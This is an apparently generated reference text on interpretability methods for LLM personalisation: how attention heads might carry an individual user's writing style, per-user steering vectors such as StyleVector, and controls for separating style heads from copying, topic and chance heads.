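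The finding that personas share heads and the near-zero overlap between users' head sets in the Preference Heads study could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A head can write one vector into the residual stream for the student and a different one for the professor, so a shared head can carry different styles. The two studies also rank heads differently, one by what a head writes and the other by the loss its removal causes. The user rankings may also be noisy.

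Settling the matter would take both scores from one model and the same users. Llama-3.1-8B would be a natural choice. Researchers could record each user's contribution scores with that user's profile and with other profiles in the prompt, while the model reads the same replies. They would also need the loss-based scores, with the split-half check suggested earlier. The possible results point to different explanations:

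- **The same heads score highly for every user, but their vectors differ.** Users share the heads, and the content of the heads' outputs carries the individual style.
- **The two halves of one user's texts give the same heads, and different users give different heads.** The model does rely on different heads for different people.
- **The two halves give different heads.** The low overlap between users tells us little.

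A further set of profiles, using thirty humorous posts that never mention humour, could link the two studies by testing whether heads 24, 30 and 32 also respond to a persona that the model has to infer.

### StyleVector: one vector per user

StyleVector, the per-user steering method that Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented at ACL 2025, does use users' own writing. GPT-3.5-turbo writes neutral replies to the user's past inputs without seeing the user's profile. The method takes the difference between Llama-2-7B-chat's activations at the last token of the real and neutral texts, and averages these differences over the user's history. It then adds the resulting vector to one whole layer. The researchers chose the layer and the steering strength for each task using validation data.

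The table gives ROUGE-L for three LaMP tasks and three longer ones from a related benchmark, LongLaMP. The retrieval column gives the score for the better of two search tools that put two of the user's past texts in the prompt.

| Task | No personalisation | Retrieval | Fine-tuning per user | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.137 |
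| Tweet paraphrasing | 0.251 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.283 |
| Abstracts | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.206 |
| Topic writing | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Reviews | 0.138 | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.145 |

StyleVector improved on the unpersonalised model by 12.8 per cent on tweets and 25.8 per cent on scholarly titles, but barely at all on abstracts. The tweet result is the most relevant to style.

In one example, the vector carried a journalist's habit of using colons and phrases such as "Tips for" in headlines. The steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers had GPT rewrite the journalist's old headlines to end in exclamation marks and recalculated the vector, the new headline also ended in one. When they removed the colons, the colon disappeared from the output. These matching changes are better evidence of style than a rise in ROUGE,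 though they come from a single case.

The neutral replies create two problems. First, they differ from the user's emails in content as well as style. If the professor's old email says that a seminar will be in Room 12, GPT-3.5-turbo cannot infer this from the subject line. Averaging removes details that occur once, but not a subject the user writes about in every email. Second, the neutral replies all come from one model, so part of every user's vector may just push the output away from GPT-3.5's style. The main comparison doesn't include steering with another user's vector, which would show how much of the gain depends on using the user's own.

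Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that steering worked best from about the middle layer onwards, and that subtracting the vector pushed scores below those of the unpersonalised model. They acknowledge that one vector may mix vocabulary, sentence structure and the organisation of a text. StyleVector also applies the vector to a whole layer, so it doesn't show which heads normally carry these features. DRESS edits individual heads, but for literary styles rather than the styles of private users.

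### Control and normal use

Steering can work at a head that normally has no influence on the model's choice of opening, as the toy model from the beginning of this reference shows. Head A writes only to u, while the later layers score the openings by 4v. If a researcher adds one unit along v to head A's output, the score rises by 4 and the opening becomes more informal.

A difference-in-means vector is safer than an arbitrary one. Head A's output differs between the student and the professor only along u, so steering with that difference would have no effect. But strong steering could still produce an effect that a head doesn't normally have, because later layers might ignore the head's normal variation and respond only when it is many times larger. Izawa and colleagues used α = 7.5 when they steered heads individually, and went up to 14 or beyond when they steered the three heads together.

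The vector's size also biases comparisons between heads. In the toy layer with v_layer = (3, 1), adding each head's own vector moves the layer's output along the persona direction by sᵢ/√10 per unit of α, which is 1.90 for head A, 1.74 for head B and −0.47 for head C. A head with a higher contribution score therefore gets a larger push towards the persona at the same α. This partly explains the reported association between contribution scores and steering effects. A fairer test would give every head a push of the same size.

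Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that successful steering can be misleading evidence for localization. Using Alpaca-7B, they revisited Li and colleagues' truthfulness experiments and selected the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate. Steering these heads with ordinary difference-in-means vectors worked far better than steering randomly chosen sets of 16 heads (16 draws, p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Most researchers would take this as strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the selected heads.

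Wang and Veitch then optimized the edit for each set of heads, training the added vectors and their strength so that the model preferred true answers to false ones. The trained edit worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning across all the model's attention layers, and it often worked just as well at the random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and editing any one of 5 of them was enough to match the fine-tuned model. None of those five had a high probe accuracy.

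The first comparison was biased because the selection and the vectors came from the same activations. If a probe performs poorly on a head, the vector from that head is also noisy, so steering it fails even if a better vector would succeed. The same objection applies to the contribution score. However, the second result shows that successful steering at one site can't identify where the model normally processes truthfulness. It doesn't show that all these heads normally carry truthfulness, because a trained edit can create a route to the output that the model otherwise never uses.

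The selected heads kept a small advantage in multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Preference Heads are also selected by the probability of fixed texts, so they could stand out on that measure without being better than other heads for controlling what the model writes.

Research on factual knowledge had already raised this concern. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues examined the MLP layers where models appear to store facts. They point out that a successful edit at one component doesn't show that the component is necessary for the behaviour, that it is the best place to edit, or that stronger localisation leads to better editing. Wang and Veitch summarise the results as showing that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, gave no insight into which layer would be best for overwriting a fact.

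### Whether causally important heads are the best to steer

Some newer studies find that the choice of heads matters a good deal when the edit is a fixed vector. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) added the same kind of difference-in-means vector to heads selected by causal effect or by probe accuracy, to stop a model from writing insecure code. Steering the causally selected heads suppressed vulnerabilities much more strongly. It reduced code-injection flaws by 25.5 per cent, compared with 17.7 per cent for steering a whole layer.

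*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) selected heads by their direct effect on the output when instructions conflict. Steering only the heads it rejected worked less well than steering a random half of all heads, and in some settings less well than no steering. Selecting heads by gradients, which also account for effects through later layers, worked about as well as selecting them by direct effect.

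Tallini and colleagues suggest why probes may be a poor guide to which heads to steer. In their models, probes could read a trait from many heads, but only a few heads wrote strongly in the directions of related words. Selecting those few heads accounted for most of their method's gain over steering every layer. But the method needs a list of words that express the trait, so it would suit the professor's formal vocabulary better than her long sentences.

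In contrast, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) selected heads by how well their activations separated two classes of reasoning, and found that steering them had no consistent advantage over steering random heads. The comparison used 512 test problems and varied the number of heads. But steering was unreliable throughout the study, and reversing the vector's sign worked about as well as keeping it, so the result reveals little about the heads.

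Choosing heads by their causal effect can therefore help with steering, even though steering is weak evidence of localisation. A head whose output the later layers already use is a sensible place to apply a fixed vector. None of these four studies tested an individual user's style, so we don't yet know whether the heads that matter most for the student's announcement are also the best ones to steer to make it more like the student's own writing.

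## Separating user-style heads from other heads and from noise

Suppose head 9 in layer 17 has passed the tests so far. Masking it raises the loss on the student's real texts, and copying its output into the professor's run makes the student's wording more likely. Subtracting the effect measured under another user's profile has also ruled out a general need for the head. It could still be any of the following:

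- an *induction head*, which repeats phrases from earlier in the prompt
- a *retrieval head*, which fetches relevant passages from the prompt
- a *topic head*, which carries the information that the student writes about football
- a chance winner, which beat a thousand other heads because of noise in the texts used to rank them.

### Heads that copy from the profile

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more likely to come next. If the student's posts often contain "ok so" and the announcement has just opened with "ok", the head attends to the "so" after each earlier "ok" and raises the probability of "so". Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that some heads also match longer sequences.

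The behaviour of induction heads doesn't depend on meaning, so researchers can look for it in meaningless text. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives a model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. In the copy, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. A head's score is its average attention to that token.

A retrieval head finds a passage because the passage is relevant to the request. In a common test, researchers hide a number in a long prompt, ask the model for it, and rank heads by their attention to the number as the model answers. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, tried this on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, after ranking its heads by how well they find the right image among several. The best head for images ranked 118th for the number, the best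 head for the number ranked 137th for images, and no head was in the top ten of both rankings.

Park and colleagues caution that the two tests also differ in other ways. Still, a standard list of retrieval heads may leave out those that fetch a user's old posts. Building the test from the profile itself would be safer, for instance by asking the model to quote what the student wrote about an exam. Researchers should also define the term, because Yang and colleagues use "retrieval head" more narrowly, for a head that turns an abstract variable into the token it stands for.

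Here, a *user-style head* means one that carries habits from the user's profile to new words. For example, if the student's posts never mention Friday, a head that carries the habit of avoiding capitals could still favour "friday" over "Friday". A copying head can't supply "friday" in this case, because it can only repeat words that are already in the prompt. It can make the announcement sound more like the student by repeating "ok so", but it would repeat the professor's "I regret to inform you" in the same way.

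### Dividing overlapping lists of heads

The top 50 style heads and the top 50 copying heads will probably overlap. Ablating each list separately would then reveal little, because the shared heads could cause the damage both times.

Park and colleagues ran into this problem when they ranked heads in two ways, by how much each head attended to the image a question was about and by how well a small trained probe could identify that image from the head's output. In four models with 1,152 heads each, the two top-100 lists shared 35 to 47 heads, whereas unrelated lists would share about nine.

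They therefore divided the heads into three groups: those on both lists, those only on the attention list, and those only on the output list. They zeroed 5 to 30 heads from each group while the models read questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" The table shows results from repeating the experiment on a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, with two images per question. The intact model answered 76.1 per cent of questions correctly. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

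| Heads removed | On both lists | Attention list only | Output list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.3 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| 10 | −18.0 | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| 30 | −21.3 | −13.2 | −1.7 |

Removing heads on both lists did the most damage. A probe could identify the right image from heads that were only on the output list, but removing those heads did little more damage than removing random ones. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, removing 25 or more heads that were only on the attention list sometimes did at least as much damage as removing heads on both lists.

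The groups also differ in attention strength. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five heads removed from the shared group ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 for attention, while the first five from the attention-only group ranked 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. Some of the shared group's larger effect may therefore come from stronger attention rather than from being on both lists.

A study of style could avoid this by matching the groups on their style scores. Suppose 18 of the 50 highest-scoring style heads also score highly on repeated random tokens. The researcher removes 15 of those 18, then 15 of the other 32 with a similar average style score. If only the first removal weakens the student's style, the model is probably imitating the student by copying. If the second removal also makes the model write "Friday" instead of the student's "friday", some heads carry a habit that copying can't explain.

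However, a short list of induction heads can leave out heads that do much of the model's copying. Wang used the weights of several models to group heads that seem set up to pass information to one another. In GPT-2-medium, one group of 47 heads included the five strongest induction heads. Removing those five reduced the model's ability to copy random tokens by only 4.7 per cent, but removing the other 42 reduced it by 75.4 per cent. If the student's style persists after a few known induction heads are removed, backup heads may still be copying it.

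### Separate contrasts for style and topic

Researchers can separate topic heads from style heads by varying one property while keeping the other fixed. Yang and colleagues did something similar with abstract rules in Llama3-70B. In "cat dog cat", the last word repeats the first, and in "dog cat cat" it repeats the second. Both examples end in "cat", so a head carries the rule if copying its output from one prompt to the other changes how the model completes a new example. In a second contrast, they kept the rule the same and swapped the positions of two words in the unfinished example, which revealed heads that carry the word itself. The two contrasts picked out heads in different layers.

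The subject-matched profiles described earlier provide one contrast for style, in which the student and someone else both write about football. A second contrast could compare the student's football posts with their posts about exams. A style head should respond mainly when the writer changes, while a topic head should respond mainly when the subject changes.

A head can respond to a contrast without being important for the behaviour. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* studied everyday problems, such as where a painting is after someone turns around. It patched every head between prompts that differed in the relation ("North of" or "South of") or in the object ("painting" or "mountain"). In gemma-4-12b, removing the heads most sensitive to the object greatly reduced the model's agreement with human answers, but removing those most sensitive to the relation reduced it less than removing random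 heads did.

### Random heads that do serious damage

Random heads are a common control, but removing them can also have large effects. In each of six models, Wang used mean ablation to remove the community with the most induction heads, then measured how much of the model's ability to copy random tokens disappeared. Wang compared each community with random sets of the same size, drawn either from any layer or with the same number of heads in each layer as the community. The control figures are medians of five draws.

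| Model | Heads removed | Community | Random, same layers | Random, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

In GPT-Neo, removing almost any 32 heads from the same layers ruins the model's copying, and Wang treats this model as a caveat rather than as evidence. Without the controls, the GPT-Neo result would look decisive. In Pythia-160m, removing random heads from the same layers did about four times as much damage as removing random heads from anywhere, so controls matched only by number of heads would have exaggerated the community's importance.

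The 90.5 per cent for Pythia-2.8B comes from the shortage of comparison heads, since 222 of the 443 heads in the same-layer control belonged to the community itself. Such a shortage is less likely with a handful of style heads.

Researchers also need to test several random sets of heads, because the effects of removing them can vary widely. In GPT-2, Wang set aside the induction heads and one head that feeds them, then removed the remaining 24 community heads. This destroyed 13.5 per cent of the copying ability. Removing each of five random sets destroyed a median of 5.6 per cent, but one set's removal destroyed 36.1 per cent.

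Five draws aren't enough for a formal test either. If the selected heads are no different from the random sets, they still have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage of the six. That chance falls to 5 per cent with 19 draws and 1 per cent with 99.

### A source run with different content

As a control in patching, a researcher can change the content of the source run and keep only the property of interest. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* did this with rules like those above. The study took the outputs of heads thought to carry the rule from a prompt with ten examples and copied them into a prompt with one. In the control, the source prompt followed the same rule but used entirely different words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the rule in which the last word repeats the first.

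| Model | No patch | Source with matching words | Source with different words | Random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |

In Llama, the patch worked equally well with different words, so the heads' effect didn't depend on the particular words. In Gemma about 69 per cent of the improvement remained, and in Qwen about 52 per cent. The rest apparently depended on the words.

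For the student, the source run could use old posts on other subjects that share no phrases with the announcement. A copying head or a topic head should then lose most of its effect, while a style head should keep it. Another source run could use a profile of thirty posts by thirty different students. If patching from that run has as much effect as patching from the student's own posts, the head probably encodes informal student writing in general rather than this student's habits.

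The same study tested sufficiency and necessity. In Gemma, patching 16 of 208 heads into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent, while patching random heads gave 0.5 per cent. The 16 heads were therefore sufficient for much of the behaviour.

The researcher, Melissa Wessel, then averaged the outputs of 29 heads into one vector and added it to the residual stream at 25 times its normal strength. Accuracy rose to 86 per cent, but fell to 13 per cent when she also removed nine later heads that fetch the answer, so the model needed those heads to use the vector. Removing the seven rule-carrying heads lowered accuracy only to 65 per cent and made no difference for the other rule, presumably because the vector already supplied what they normally contribute. A head can therefore be necessary when the model works from examples but not when a vector supplies the rule.

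### Chance winners among a thousand heads

If 1,024 heads are each tested at the 5 per cent level, about 51 will pass by chance even if none of them matters. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of heads. Each head then needs a p-value below about 0.00005, which means an effect roughly 3.9 standard errors above zero instead of 1.6.

Wessel used a permutation test that compares each head with the luckiest of all the heads. Adapted to the student and other users, it works as follows:

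1. Calculate each head's double difference for every user, and average over users.
2. For a random half of the users, on average, swap the labels "own profile" and "other profile". This reverses the sign of those users' scores for all heads at once.
3. Recalculate the averages and note the highest score of any head.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times. A head passes if its real score exceeds 95 per cent of the highest scores.

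If the profile makes no difference, the labels are interchangeable, so the shuffled scores show how high the best head would score by chance. Wang instead controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of selected items that are false, at 5 per cent when selecting connections between heads. If 40 heads passed such a test, we would expect about two to be false. That error rate is acceptable for a shortlist, but not for a claim about one particular head.

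Choosing the highest-scoring heads also exaggerates their effects. In the earlier example of noisy rankings, each score had a standard error of 0.01 nats, so the best of 1,024 heads would score about 0.032 even if none had any effect. If the heads' true effects varied as much as the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 around zero, the top head would score about 0.046 on average, but its true effect would average only 0.023. The researcher therefore has to remeasure the selected heads on texts not used to select them.

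### Whether a second sample gives the same heads

The split-half check suggested earlier ranks the heads separately on two random halves of a user's texts. If the student's halves share 20 of their top 50 heads, but the student and the professor share only five, the two users' styles probably depend on different heads.

Park and colleagues split their test questions in half in this way. Under one scoring method, the two halves shared 84 to 87 of their top 100 heads. Under another, they shared only 61 to 71, because the 1st and 100th heads differed by just 1.8 to 4.3 points and a little noise could reorder them. The questions came from a general pool, not from one person's writing. Thirty posts would probably give a much less stable ranking, especially since some have to serve as the profile and others as the texts to predict. LaMP's journalists are more suitable because their profiles are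 far longer.

Two random halves of a user's posts can also produce similar head rankings because both contain posts about football. A stricter split puts the football posts in one half and the exam posts in the other. A head that encodes style should rank highly in both halves, while a head that responds to football should rank highly only in the first.

Research on circuits, the sets of connected components that perform a task, gives reason to expect unstable results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the score of a single connection in GPT-2 small could vary widely between inputs. It also searched for circuits in bootstrap samples, datasets drawn at random, with repetition, from the original data. These circuits differed between samples and reproduced the models' behaviour less faithfully than those from the paper's other resampling methods. Relative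 fluctuations were larger with edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, than with exact ablation, which is another reason to confirm shortlisted heads with real patches.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate the effect of a new sample from that of new wording. Their improved search method greatly reduced the variation between samples. Variation from rewording was harder to reduce because prompts with different templates tended to activate different circuits, so more examples with the same template wouldn't solve it. A study of the student's style should therefore word the request in several ways, such as "announce the change" and "tell your classmates that the seminar has moved".

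Head rankings are sometimes stable. Wessel ranked Gemma's rule-carrying and answer-fetching heads separately, and found that at least four of the top five in each group stayed the same from one tested number of examples to the next. However, her prompts had a fixed form and a single right answer, and none of these studies examined a user's style.

Confidence intervals should reflect the number of users as well as the number of texts. Suppose a study has 40 users with 25 texts each, and removing a head raises the loss by 0.012 nats on average. The effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 between users and 0.10 between texts by the same user. Treating all 1,000 texts as independent gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.005 to 0.019, which excludes zero. Allowing for the differences between users gives about −0.005 to 0.029, which includes zero. To estimate this wider interval, a researcher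 can repeatedly draw 40 users at random with replacement, keep each user's texts together, and recalculate the average.

### One complete experiment

The experiment below tests whether a model has heads that carry the style of whichever user is in the prompt.

1. **Divide the data.** Choose 60 users with at least 100 texts each on two or more subjects. Set 20 users aside for the final test. For the other 40, separate the texts used to rank heads from those used to choose how many to keep, and hold back one subject per user. Decide on the measures and thresholds in advance.
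2. **Check that the model imitates the users.** Compare text written with each user's own profile and with a profile by another user on the same subjects. If the two are equally close to the user's style, there is no personal imitation to explain.
3. **Rank the heads.** Calculate each head's double difference with the same two profiles, using resample ablation and several wordings of the request. Apply the permutation test. With 1,024 heads, this takes 2,050 runs per text, or 1.64 million for 20 texts from each of 40 users, so a gradient-based shortlist may be necessary. Patch the shortlisted heads in both directions to find some of those that ablation misses because of backups.
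4. **Identify the rivals.** Rank the same heads on repeated random tokens, on quoting from the profile, and on changes of subject. Divide the style list according to these rankings, and use the second set of texts to choose how many heads to test from each group.
5. **Test necessity.** Remove each group while the model writes freely. Compare it with 99 random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer, and exclude the candidates from those sets.
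6. **Test sufficiency.** Copy each group's outputs from a run with the user's profile into a run with another user's. Repeat this with source profiles that share neither subject nor phrases with the reply, and with a profile assembled from many users.
7. **Run the final test once.** Use the 20 new users and the held-back subjects. Report intervals over users, with separate results for punctuation, vocabulary, factual accuracy and fluency.

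If the claim is instead that each user has different heads, the researcher should rank the heads separately for each user and test them on that user's held-out texts. The heads would not need to work for new users, but split-half reliability would be essential.

The table shows what to expect from four kinds of head in the student's case. It assumes that no backup head compensates.

| Test | User-style head | General fluency head | Profile-copying head | Topic head |
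|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it with the student's posts in the prompt | Loss on the student's text rises | Loss rises | Loss rises where the text repeats the posts | Loss rises if the subject is the same |
| Remove it with another student's posts on the same subject | Smaller rise | Same rise | Smaller rise | Similar rise |
| Patch from the student's posts on other subjects, with no shared phrases | Student's style becomes more likely | Little change | Little change | Little change in style |
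| Remove it on repeated random tokens | Copying continues | Copying may suffer | Copying weakens | Copying continues |
| Remove it on a held-back subject | Effect on style remains | General damage remains | Effect shrinks if fewer phrases recur | Effect mostly disappears |
| Read the announcement written without it | Neutral style, right day | Clumsy or wrong for any user | "ok so" disappears, "friday" stays lower case | Same style, fewer references to the student's interests |

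A head that was selected by chance should show no consistent effect in any row when tested on fresh texts. A real head may fit more than one column, since it could copy "ok so" and also favour lower case in new words. For example, removing it might lower the style score by 10 points on ordinary texts, but by only 4 points on texts of similar length and subject that share no phrases with the posts. Copying would then account for up to 6 of the 10 points, and the other 4 would be evidence for a user-style head.
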